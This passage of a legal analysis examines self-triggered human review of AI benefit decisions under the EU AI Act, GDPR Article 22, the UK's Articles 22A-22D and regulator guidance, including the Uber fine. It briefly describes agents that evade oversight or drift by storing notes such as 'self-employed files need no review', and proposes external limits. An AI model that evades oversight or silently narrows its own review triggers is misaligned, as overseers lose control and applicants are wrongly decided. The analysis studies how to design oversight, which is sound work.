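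So the answer depends on what the provider planned. It could claim to have foreseen the change because its documents say that "referral criteria may adapt to experience". That claim is weak for a system that keeps learning, because the wording is too vague to pre-determine any particular change. Article 43(4) exempts such a system's changes only if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed them then. The EU's Court of Justice has also objected to self-learning criteria in the screening of air passengers, though under a different law.

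A proper plan would be more specific. It might let the system stop referring a category of files only after officials had carefully checked 1,000 of them and corrected fewer than five. It might also require the system to keep referring all proposed refusals, and set a floor of 850 referrals per 10,000 applications, the level at which the provider had tested the system. A fall to 700 would then be outside what the provider had assessed. Schnurr likewise reads the exemption as requiring learning to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

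Schnurr also observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider could try to plan for every referral rate from 1,000 down to zero, so that no reduction ever counted as a modification. It would then have to show that the system complies throughout that range, including with no referrals, which it could hardly do for a benefits system. But because the provider carries out this assessment itself, a regulator might not discover that the range was unrealistic until the system had been in use for some time.

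Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. If referrals fall by 1% a month, they go from 1,000 to about 700 in three years, and no single month's change looks like a modification. EU product law developed its idea of modification for separate events such as software updates, whereas an agent can change continuously. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch as the deepest structural tension in the current framework. They distinguish behaviour that the provider anticipated and tested, such as choosing among documented tools, from learning that alters the model after deployment. They consider unplanned drift the hardest case, including drift caused by memory that an agent carries from one session to the next. An agent that has stored the note "self-employed files need no review" could drift in this way without any change to its underlying model.

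The proposed remedy is to save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals and compare its behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment. Comparing each month only with the month before would miss a slow decline. The provider also has to look at more than the number of referrals, which can fall because applications have become simpler, even if the system hasn't changed. The number can also stay at 1,000 while the system stops referring 300 files from self-employed applicants and refers 300 harmless student files instead.

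If the change is a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment even if the same authority keeps using it. Schnurr explains that a third party who makes such a modification becomes the provider of the modified system. An authority that switched on a learning function against the instructions could therefore become the provider. If the system changed its criteria without anyone's intervention, there is no third party. The Act does not explicitly assign responsibility in that case, but the original provider is the natural one to hold responsible because it built a system capable of making the change.

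Schnurr wants the Commission's future guidance to cover changes to safety thresholds and human oversight arrangements, since both may affect compliance. Such guidance would also help deployers. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and Schnurr leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. For the benefits system, a clear range in the instructions would settle most such questions. Lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.88 would be a planned change, but lowering it to 0.70 would not.

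### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's measures

All this assumes that deployers follow providers' instructions, which Gardhouse and colleagues argue the Act barely requires. The provider must design for oversight and specify measures for the deployer, but they think the deployer's general duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension if risks arise. On that reading, the deployer's only explicit oversight obligation is to assign competent people. They find this odd because deployers are closest to what the system does.

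The text of Article 26 gives deployers less discretion than this. Paragraph 1 requires them to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. If the instructions require the authority to audit 300 unreferred applications a month, an authority that runs no audit is not following them.

Paragraph 3 supports this reading. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The authority may therefore decide which officials do the audit and on which day, but this freedom would make little sense if implementing the measures were optional. The monitoring duty in paragraph 5 also refers to the instructions, so the provider can determine how active the monitoring must be.

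Paragraph 1 creates the duty on its own, so the duty stands even if paragraph 3 only assumes it, as Gardhouse and colleagues could fairly reply. They could also fairly point out that Article 3(15) defines instructions as information that the provider supplies to inform the deployer, which sounds weaker than a set of orders. But paragraph 1 would achieve little if deployers could treat the instructions merely as information.

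Their criticism is much stronger where the instructions are vague. An instruction to "ensure appropriate human oversight" requires almost nothing specific of the authority. Providers also have a commercial reason to write such instructions, because customers buy self-triggered review to save staff time and a demanding audit takes up some of that time. Article 26(1) does bind deployers to the provider's measures, but the duty is only as specific as the provider's description of them. A regulator checking whether the authority is overseeing its system properly should start by reading the instructions.

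### Limits that the model cannot override

Even precise instructions may not restrain an agent that has learned in training to evade oversight, so Nannini and colleagues argue for constraints outside the model. They make the same argument about security. An agent that summarises emails could ignore an instruction not to delete any, but it can't delete them if it has read-only access to the inbox.

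A trigger can work in the same way. The authority's payment software could reject any refusal, and any payment above €5,000, unless an official had approved it. The agent could still ask for additional reviews, but it could not skip the required ones. This is a clear example of the constraints that recital 73 describes, and there is no doubt about who chose the trigger.

Nannini and colleagues propose that software outside the agent assign a level of oversight to each action before the agent carries it out, rather than just block a list of actions. The level can range from a check afterwards, through live supervision, to approval in advance. It depends partly on the type of action and partly on current data, so a credit decision with a score near the pass mark would get closer oversight than one far from it. While an action waits for a person, the agent carries on with any steps that don't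 depend on it. They acknowledge that no existing system does all this.

The scheme would also let the outside software trigger oversight itself. If that software relies on the agent's reported confidence, neither will flag a payslip that the agent misreads with high confidence. If it uses another AI model to estimate risk, the authority has only moved the choice from one machine to another. Outside enforcement prevents the agent from loosening the limits, but people still have to choose them well. For example, a limit of €5,000 will not catch a wrong payment of €900 that looks ordinary.

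### Conditions that people write before the agent acts

In their scheme of anticipatory oversight, Baum and colleagues focus on how people should choose those limits. They call the full set a "normative agenda", which includes values, rules and conditions for calling a person. The agent may recognise that a condition applies, but a person has set it in advance.

Baum and colleagues draw on older research about people who supervise automated machinery, in which the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. As machines do more on their own, monitoring becomes less practical, so more of the supervisor's useful work has to happen before and after the machine runs. Managers who delegate to employees work in much the same way, but they can rely on an employee's training and talk through a misunderstanding.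 Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can count on either with an AI agent, so the person delegating has to write down both the task and the reasons for it. The benefits authority might tell its agent that no household should go without income because of a missing document, and that it must call an official before any decision that could have that effect.

The agent still has to interpret the agenda. Baum and colleagues identify failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and responsibility lies in a different place for each. The authority might forget to mention foreign payslips (specification), or its technical staff might turn a sensible policy into a poor prompt (translation). The agent might disregard the prompt (compliance), or officials might never read the logs (inspection). Outside constraints, which Nannini and colleagues propose, complement this approach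 because they help mainly when the agent disregards its instructions. They don't correct an agenda that left something out.

Baum and colleagues hold the person who sets the agenda morally answerable for what the agent does, even without fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. The AI Act divides this role between the provider and the deployer. The provider identifies the oversight measures, and the deployer, who sees the results every week, is in the best position to improve them. However, a deploying authority that keeps rewriting the conditions under which its agent calls an official may move beyond what the provider assessed, and a large enough change could make the authority the provider of a modified system. To avoid this, the provider would have to cover the revisions in its original assessment by stating which conditions the authority may change, how far, and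 what tests it must run before the new version handles real applications.

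## Cases the system decides without calling anyone

The provider and the authority could agree on a sensible trigger, test it, keep it within limits and still break data protection law. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the 9,000 decisions that no official looked at are solely automated, however well officials handle the other 1,000. In the EU, the authority therefore needs one of three exceptions to make them. In the UK, it can usually make them if it gives applicants certain safeguards.

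### The EU rule and its exceptions

Under Article 22(1), people have the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, traces the rule to a fear that full automation harms human dignity and lets decision-makers abdicate responsibility. An organisation may take such a decision only if:

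- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards. The article also allows automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

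The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as Mireille Hildebrandt explains in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, also reads it as a qualified prohibition. On that view, the authority needs its exception in place before the system decides any file alone. The word "right" in the article might also be read to mean that the authority can automate freely until somebody objects, and Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, considered the point unsettled.

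Two of the exceptions are of little use to a benefits authority. People who apply for a public benefit are not making a contract, and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse consent unless an official could decide the claim just as quickly. The remaining exception is a law that authorises the automation. Without one, the authority breaks Article 22 in all 9,000 cases that the system does not refer to a person, including the 8,910 it decides correctly.

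A private lender with a similar system has a better claim to the contract exception, though self-triggered review makes that claim harder to defend. If its staff already decide 1,000 of every 10,000 files, people can evidently do the work, and the lender has to explain why automation is necessary for the rest. It could reply that having staff read every file would make small loans too slow or too expensive to offer.

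The European Commission has proposed an amendment that would help the lender by making clear that an automated decision can be permissible even where a person could have made it. The amendment is part of a wider proposal of 19 November 2025, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists as COM(2025) 837. The wider proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU has already adopted and which delayed Article 14 of the AI Act.

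The amendment is not law, so Article 22 still applies as it stands. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the Commission's text would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop this structural change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). That draft is weak evidence of the negotiating position the governments agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

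### The UK replacement

In the UK, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the result as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

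Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. As in the EU, the rules cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect.

Article 22B still prohibits automating two kinds of decision. The first is a decision based even partly on special category data, which includes health data. An organisation may automate it only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a contract makes the decision necessary or the law requires or authorises it. The second is a decision for which the organisation relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes that it can pursue without weighing its aims against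 people's rights.

For everything else, the safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to inform people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

A British benefits authority could therefore let the system decide most of the 9,000 files without first finding an exception. But if 600 of them concern disability payments and contain medical evidence, Article 22B applies to those 600, whatever their confidence scores. The authority would need to meet one of the stricter conditions or write a fixed rule that sends every file with medical evidence to an official.

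Under Article 22D, UK ministers may make regulations declaring that a described type of case does, or does not, have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations. This power could settle much of the UK argument about self-triggered review, because ministers could try to declare that systems that refer doubtful files to staff meet the standard, or could rule that they don't.

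### Why reviewing some files does not cover the others

An authority might argue that its process as a whole is not "solely" automated, because officials decide 1,000 difficult files, a manager chose the confidence cut-off, and the staff are well trained.

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified the weakness in this defence. Under selective automation, an organisation's process can have adequate human input overall while some people receive none. An average conceals this. If officials spend 500 hours on the 10,000 applications, the average is three minutes per applicant, even if they spend half an hour on each referred file and no time on the others. An applicant who is wrongly refused without referral gains nothing from the care officials took over other people's files.

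The wording of both laws supports the applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns "a decision" and its effects on a particular person. The test in the UK's Article 22A is whether a human was involved in taking "the decision", so involvement in other decisions does not count.

The ICO took the same view in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the regulator tells organisations to apply its criteria for human involvement every time they make a decision about a person. What those criteria demand of an official who does open a file is a separate matter. For the unreferred files, three other points in the draft are decisive:

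- Ad hoc spot checks are insufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks still have no human involvement.
- Designing or building the system does not count, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.
- The involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the person involved can still change it.

So a random audit, though useful under Article 14 of the AI Act, mostly doesn't solve the problem. Auditing 300 unreferred files leaves the other 8,700 decisions as automated as before. Even the 300 audited decisions count as human only if officials look at them before they take effect. The manager's choice of a cut-off doesn't make the decisions human either, because it is part of the system's design.

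The authority could avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having officials review all 9,000 files. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one full-time official, and the authority would have little reason to keep a trigger. In practice, an organisation that uses self-triggered review to save time is making solely automated decisions and has to comply with the rules for them.

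Judging each decision separately does encourage the rubber-stamping that Baum and Laux describe, and officials might prevent more errors if they spent the same hours auditing samples and correcting the system. But this is an argument about what the law should reward, and auditing a sample still leaves the other files unread. The UK approach already reduces the problem by allowing most automated decisions as long as the safeguards are in place.

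Section 80 also shows that Parliament chose a looser test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence it. If the benefits authority held all payments overnight and let an official cancel any of them, its decisions would probably not count as entirely automated under this test, even if the official never opened a file. Articles 22A to 22D contain no such wording and require human involvement in the decision itself.

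Many organisations may be making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO notes that many class their systems as decision support rather than automated decision-making. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. These figures don't show how many outputs the organisations check. A firm that reads one output in ten could honestly report that it checks them, but under the ICO's test the other nine would be solely automated decisions if their effects were significant.

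The ICO's guidance is not final. The ICO took comments until 29 May (ICO, 2026) and says it will withdraw the previous version once it has finished the new one (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). It appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the same positions to feed into a statutory code of practice (*New ICO guidance on ADM*, 2026). The ICO could still relax its position on spot checks, but it would have to explain how checking one applicant's file involves a person in the decision about another's.

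### Other difficulties with processes in several stages

Binns and Veale raise four further complications, all of which can arise in the benefits system:

- It may be unclear where the decision is. The authority could locate it in the official's signature, in the system's proposal or in the sorting that determined whether an official saw the file.
- An effect may be significant only for some people. If a fraud check could stop anyone's payments but stops very few, lawyers can disagree about whether it is a significant decision for everyone it checks or only for those who lose their money.
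- An early automated step can close off results before a person becomes involved. If the system has already marked an applicant as ineligible for hardship payments and removed that option from the screen, a conscientious official will choose among the options that remain.
- Concentrating on the last step can distract from earlier ones. An official may sign every refusal after reading only a summary that the system wrote, and that summary may have done more to produce the refusal than the signature did.

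They predicted that courts and regulators would struggle to find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic systems. The ICO's draft is clear on selective automation, but where the decision is made has proved harder to determine.

### Whether sorting the files is itself a decision

For the 9,000 unreferred files, it makes little practical difference whether the choice not to refer is a separate decision. The system decides these files itself, so the applicants receive a solely automated decision about the benefit. The issue matters for the 1,000 people whose files go to an official. The authority will say that a person decided their cases, but the applicants may reply that the system had already affected them significantly by picking them out.

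The EU's Court of Justice moved some way towards that reply in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan after receiving one of these scores. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision, even though the bank decides on the loan, if the lender draws strongly on the score. Palmiotto summarises the test as whether the score plays a "determining role".

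Davis and Schwemer had argued for a broad reading of "decision" a few months earlier. They pointed out that under recital 71 of the GDPR a decision may include a "measure", and they found it absurd that an organisation could escape the article by placing a person somewhere in the process, however little that person did. They also acknowledged the counterargument that if every automated step on the way to a human decision is itself a decision, the word "solely" no longer excludes anything.

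The SCHUFA ruling does not go that far, because it depends on how strongly the later decision-maker relies on the earlier output. Palmiotto warns that the facts were unusually clear, with evidence that the bank had no real discretion, and that a "determining role" will be harder to establish elsewhere. A referral, for example, determines that an official will look at the file, but not what the official will conclude. If 790 of the 1,000 referred files contain no errors, and officials treat them as correct, the referral has not determined the result.

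SCHUFA does not bind UK courts because the judgment came after the UK left the EU. The ICO separately took a similar position. Its guidance *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, which predates the 2025 Act, advises organisations to identify the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the significant effect.

Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials scrutinised applicants at the higher levels more closely. Two campaigning organisations, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged the tool as discriminatory and opaque. As Palmiotto recounts, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In August 2020, it agreed to stop using the tool before the court could hear the case, so no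 court ruled on that defence.

The Home Office is right that allocating cases differs from deciding them, but its distinction understates the effects of allocation. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 benefit applicants have foreign payslips, and the system refers 300 of them (60%) but only 700 of the other 9,500 (about 7%). An unreferred applicant gets an answer in two days, while a referred one waits five weeks. Even if officials then decide every file perfectly, most applicants with foreign payslips will have waited five weeks without income because of an automated judgement about their papers. For someone with no savings, that delay could well count as a similarly significant effect.

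Sorting can also do lasting damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Palmiotto cites, an algorithm's risk assessments contributed to accusations that drove thousands of families into debt, although the algorithm did not take the final decisions. The authorities also took more than a thousand children into care. Public bodies still use many similar tools. The ICO's impact assessment mentions a UK government register that listed more than 100 algorithmic tools in November 2025, including some that score the risk of benefit claims and set priorities for tax investigations.

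The answer also depends on how the trigger is designed. In the ICO's draft, a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, and a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person is not making a decision of its own. The ICO's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. A rule that refers every file in which declared income differs from the tax record by more than €500 seems much the same, so people at the authority chose which files to refer. An agent that reads the file and judges whether the consequences are serious is evaluating the applicant's circumstances. A confidence score falls in between, because it rates the system's own proposal but is calculated from the applicant's data.

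These points favour treating a referral as a decision in its own right only when the system exercises some judgement and the sorting has serious consequences, such as a long loss of income or an intrusive investigation. A wider rule would require a person to approve even the order of a queue, while a narrower one would let an organisation use an algorithm to delay cases for months and avoid Article 22 because an official signed the final letter. An authority can reduce the risk quite cheaply by limiting how long referred applicants wait or by making provisional payments in the meantime.

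### Granting automatically and referring every refusal

A popular design avoids many of these difficulties by letting the system grant applications itself but sending every proposed refusal to an official. The rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, follow this pattern. According to Palmiotto, the scheme automatically authorises travel if a search of databases, a watchlist and risk indicators finds no match, and otherwise sends the application to staff in a member state. Norway's immigration directorate has likewise automated positive decisions on some residence and citizenship applications.

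The design lowers the legal risk because officials decide the cases of all the people with most reason to complain. Applicants who got everything they asked for seldom challenge the decision, and they would struggle to show that it harmed them. Lawmakers may also find it easier to authorise automatic approvals than automatic refusals, as the ETIAS rules suggest.

The automatic grants still fall under Article 22, however, because it covers decisions with legal effects, whether or not those effects are bad. The EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement, by contrast, refers to an "adverse" legal effect. Binns and Veale infer from this difference that the legislators meant the GDPR to cover favourable decisions as well, and Palmiotto adopts their argument.

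The same argument is even stronger in the UK. Section 80 of the 2025 Act includes the word "adverse" in its definition for law enforcement but not in the one in Article 22A. Because both definitions are in the same section, the difference is hard to explain as a drafting mistake. The ICO's draft also gives "approving or refusing" access to a benefit as an example of a legal effect. An EU authority that automates only its approvals therefore still needs an exception, and a British one must still give applicants safeguards.

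The design also has practical weaknesses, because many decisions that disappoint applicants are formally grants. Suppose the system proposes to refuse 1,500 applications, which go to officials, and pays the other 8,500 automatically. Of these awards, 50 are too low. A family that should receive €650 a month gets €400. The system has in effect refused it €250 a month, but the application is recorded as successful and no official sees it. The authority could close part of this gap by counting an award as a refusal whenever it is below the highest amount that the applicant's declared circumstances might justify. Officials would then review more files, and the system would save less time.

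Awards that are too high can hurt people later. An applicant who receives €900 too much may have spent it by the time the authority notices and asks for it back. Where supply is limited, approving one person can also mean refusing another. If the authority has 200 flats and the system allocates all of them automatically, the 201st household gets no flat, even though the system never proposed to refuse anyone.

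Officials under this design also see only the applications the system proposes to refuse, never the similar ones it paid. If the system pays applicants with domestic payslips and proposes to refuse otherwise identical applicants with foreign ones, an official who reads only the second group can't discover the difference by comparing files. If officials confirmed nearly every proposal, the SCHUFA problem would return, because the system's proposal would then play the determining role.

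With some systems, it is hard to know who has been significantly affected. A bank might screen a million payments and freeze 200 accounts, and the customers whose payments went through would not notice the screening. The ICO treats a frozen account as a possible significant decision. It advises organisations that are unsure whether they can tell who will be significantly affected to apply the safeguards to everyone. This is cautious advice, but the safeguards require little work for people who have nothing to contest.

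### Review that the applicant can demand

Self-triggered review starts when the system flags a case, whereas the human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR and the UK's Article 22C starts when the affected person asks for it. Organisations sometimes present one as if it could replace the other, particularly when they say a process has "human review where needed".

A decision that a system makes alone is still automated even if the applicant can demand a review. In one example from the ICO's draft, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and no person looks at a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. The bank must let customers challenge the decision to automate it lawfully, so it cannot use that right as proof that the rules for automated decisions don't apply.

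Referrals cannot replace the right to demand review either. The system may be most confident in a case where the applicant knows it is wrong. For instance, it may misread a new type of payslip and give its proposal a confidence score of 0.97, even though the applicant can see that the income figure is false.

Demand-led review misses different errors. Suppose the 90 missed cases consist of 30 wrongful refusals, 25 underpayments and 35 overpayments. If 20 of the people refused and 5 of those underpaid ask for a review, and officials correct all 25 mistakes, 65 errors remain. Most people who receive a plausible amount don't check the calculation. Those who don't complain may also have the least time, confidence or command of the language.

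The right is of little use to applicants who do not know that a machine made the decision, or why. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO's draft requires information about the actual outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it, so repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. A letter that says only "we assessed your application under our standard procedures" would not meet this requirement. If the letter also gave the income figure the system used and explained how to reach an official, the applicant could spot the misread payslip and report it.

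With self-triggered review, the authority also has to track which applicants hold these rights. The 9,000 applicants whose cases the system decided alone hold them. The other 1,000 do not hold them under Article 22 if an official meaningfully reviewed their files, though they may have ordinary rights of appeal. If the review turns out to have been a formality, the authority will have denied them safeguards it owed them. Offering all 10,000 applicants the same route to an official would be simpler and safer.

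A request for human intervention must not depend on another automated decision about whether to involve a person. If an authority let a chatbot handle complaints and forward only those it classified as well founded, applicants whose complaints it rejected would have asked for human intervention and received a second automated decision. The UK provision requires safeguards that "enable the data subject to obtain human intervention", which is difficult to reconcile with a system that can refuse the request.

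UK law enforcement rules contain a third arrangement. The police may sometimes withhold the usual safeguards, for example because telling a suspect about a decision would obstruct an investigation. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then requires them to reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A person must therefore review every such decision, even if the system reported no uncertainty and the suspect never knew there was a decision to challenge.

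## When review of a referred case counts as human involvement

The authority can name an official who decided each of the 1,000 applications that the system refers. This takes an application outside the rules on solely automated decisions only if the official's review was meaningful. The GDPR does not define "meaningful", and the UK text adds only that profiling is relevant, so regulators have written their own criteria. These mostly concern the reviewer's powers, knowledge and working conditions. Self-triggered review adds a difficulty because the system under review also determines which files the official sees, what question comes with them and when they arrive.

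### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 has five criteria. The person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
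- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A junior official who can only add a comment for a manager has influence but not authority. The ICO's list is not exhaustive, and the ICO also tells organisations to record how the person took part.

In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. The human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, so a machine can pick out the case without the decision becoming solely automated. However, the trigger is a fixed rule, and the system gives the manager no recommendation about the warning.

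The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, takes a stricter position using a very similar example in the consultation draft of its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). An algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment, which the clocking-in data would not show. The authority warns that the decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider information that the algorithm left out. The review by the ICO's manager, which passes the British test, might therefore fail the Dutch one because the manager looks only at the clocking-in data.

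The Dutch draft also pays more attention to working conditions. It says reviewers need enough time but sets no minimum, because the time needed depends on the decision. Reviewers must be free to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. The draft cites public employment offices in Poland, where staff could change the algorithm's results but rarely did because they feared punishment for mistakes. A handbook told them that the system recorded every correction.

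The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help, although Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises it as a set of requirements. An organisation that departs from one of the guidance's suggestions does not automatically break the law, but it would still have to explain to the authority why its reviewers made a real difference.

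California has put its definition into binding regulations. Under CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, human involvement requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
- reviews and analyses that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
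- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The second condition is closer to the Dutch position than to the ICO's, because it expressly extends to other relevant information. It also requires the reviewer to do something, so an experienced manager who approves a file without opening it fails the test, whatever powers the job description gives them.

If a Californian business uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision and its reviewers do not meet the standard for human involvement, it must comply with the rules on that technology, including those on advance notice and requests to opt out. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The regulations would not cover the benefits authority, because they classify government entities as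 "nonbusinesses", but they could cover a large private landlord that screened tenants in the same way.

California does not require such a landlord to have a reviewer. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that the agency removed a proposed duty to evaluate the need for human involvement as part of a risk assessment. The definition only determines which businesses must follow the rules on automated decisions.

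### The Uber and Ola cases

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly over how it deactivated drivers' accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

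Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes an Uber spokesperson who strongly disagreed with the regulator's decision and said that the company's policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute the outcome. But CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions about drivers. Both accounts may be true, because Uber described its current policies, while the authority examined what happened up to 2022 and accepts that the violations have stopped. A review that begins only when a blocked driver complains would also come too late to make the original decision a human one.

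Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision yet. Even if the fine is upheld, it will not establish how much review is enough, because the authority found no review.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to that question in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber argued that its staff had examined the signs of fraud before it dismissed several drivers. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it ordered the company to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers' work. The Uber ruling matters more for the benefits authority, because it means that an employer or public body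 needs evidence of what its staff did and cannot rely on their mere presence in the process.

The fine also shows the risk of letting a system act against people before a reviewer sees their case. Suppose the benefits system suspends a family's payments whenever it refers their file, and an official reads the file carefully five weeks later. The official's decision may be a human one, but the system alone decided to suspend the payments. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at Uber's deactivations first.

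The Dutch authority has applied the same principle to public bodies that use software to select people for closer checks. Under its October 2024 advice, they may do this without specific legislation if they have addressed the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then meaningfully assesses the case (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). A later letter adds two conditions that suit self-triggered review well: any significant consequences of being selected may begin only after meaningful human intervention, and the selection must not automatically have other significant consequences (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

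The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, had trouble with the first of these conditions. According to its reply, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority could not yet demonstrate that it did. A benefits authority could face the same criticism even if its officials work conscientiously, because a log containing only "referred, approved" would leave no record of what they considered.

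### What the system chooses when it refers a file

Suppose an agent sends an official this referral: "The employer's name on the payslip does not match the tax record. Income €1,900 a month. Proposed award €400. Approve?" The official looks up the employer, finds that it changed its name last year and clicks "approve". But the agent misread the payslip, which shows an income of €1,400, and the family should receive €650.

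The official did the work competently and solved the problem in the referral. They had the training and the power to change the award, and they acted before the authority paid anyone. This appears to satisfy four of the ICO's five criteria. The review fails the remaining one, taking the relevant data into account, because the official relied on the agent's summary and never checked the income. It would also fail California's test, since the payslip is plainly relevant information. The criteria are therefore adequate for this case, but the authority's records would look the same whether or not the official had opened the payslip.

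This problem is particularly serious in self-triggered review because a system can report only the uncertainty it detects. The agent flagged the employer's name for review because its confidence was low, but it presented a misread income figure as fact because its confidence in that figure was high. A referral containing only the stated doubt and the preferred answer directs the official's attention away from errors the system cannot detect.

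Narrow questions can improve review, though, because an official who has to settle one disputed fact can do so thoroughly, and may find more errors than a colleague who skims forty pages. If the authority had tested the agent's income figures and found them wrong in only one file in a thousand, officials could reasonably spend less time on them. But the authority should use such tests to decide which parts of a file need less attention, because an agent that makes that choice for each file determines how much of the decision the official really takes.

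The order in which officials see information also matters. The Dutch draft warns of anchoring, the tendency to judge everything against what one saw first. It gives the label "potential fraudster" as an example, and cites research in which people were more likely to see a risk when shown an algorithm's risk score. An official who first reads "Proposed award €400" will probably look for reasons to accept or reject €400 rather than work out the award. The authority could show the application and the payslip first, have the official enter the income, and only then display the agent's proposal. This takes longer, but it would have exposed the misread payslip.

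A system can also limit the decisions an official can make. If the official can only approve or refuse the claim, they cannot pay the undisputed part now and ask the family about the rest. The Dutch draft treats such yes-or-no choices as a sign that the algorithm is reducing the official's autonomy, especially if officials could find tailored solutions before they used the algorithm.

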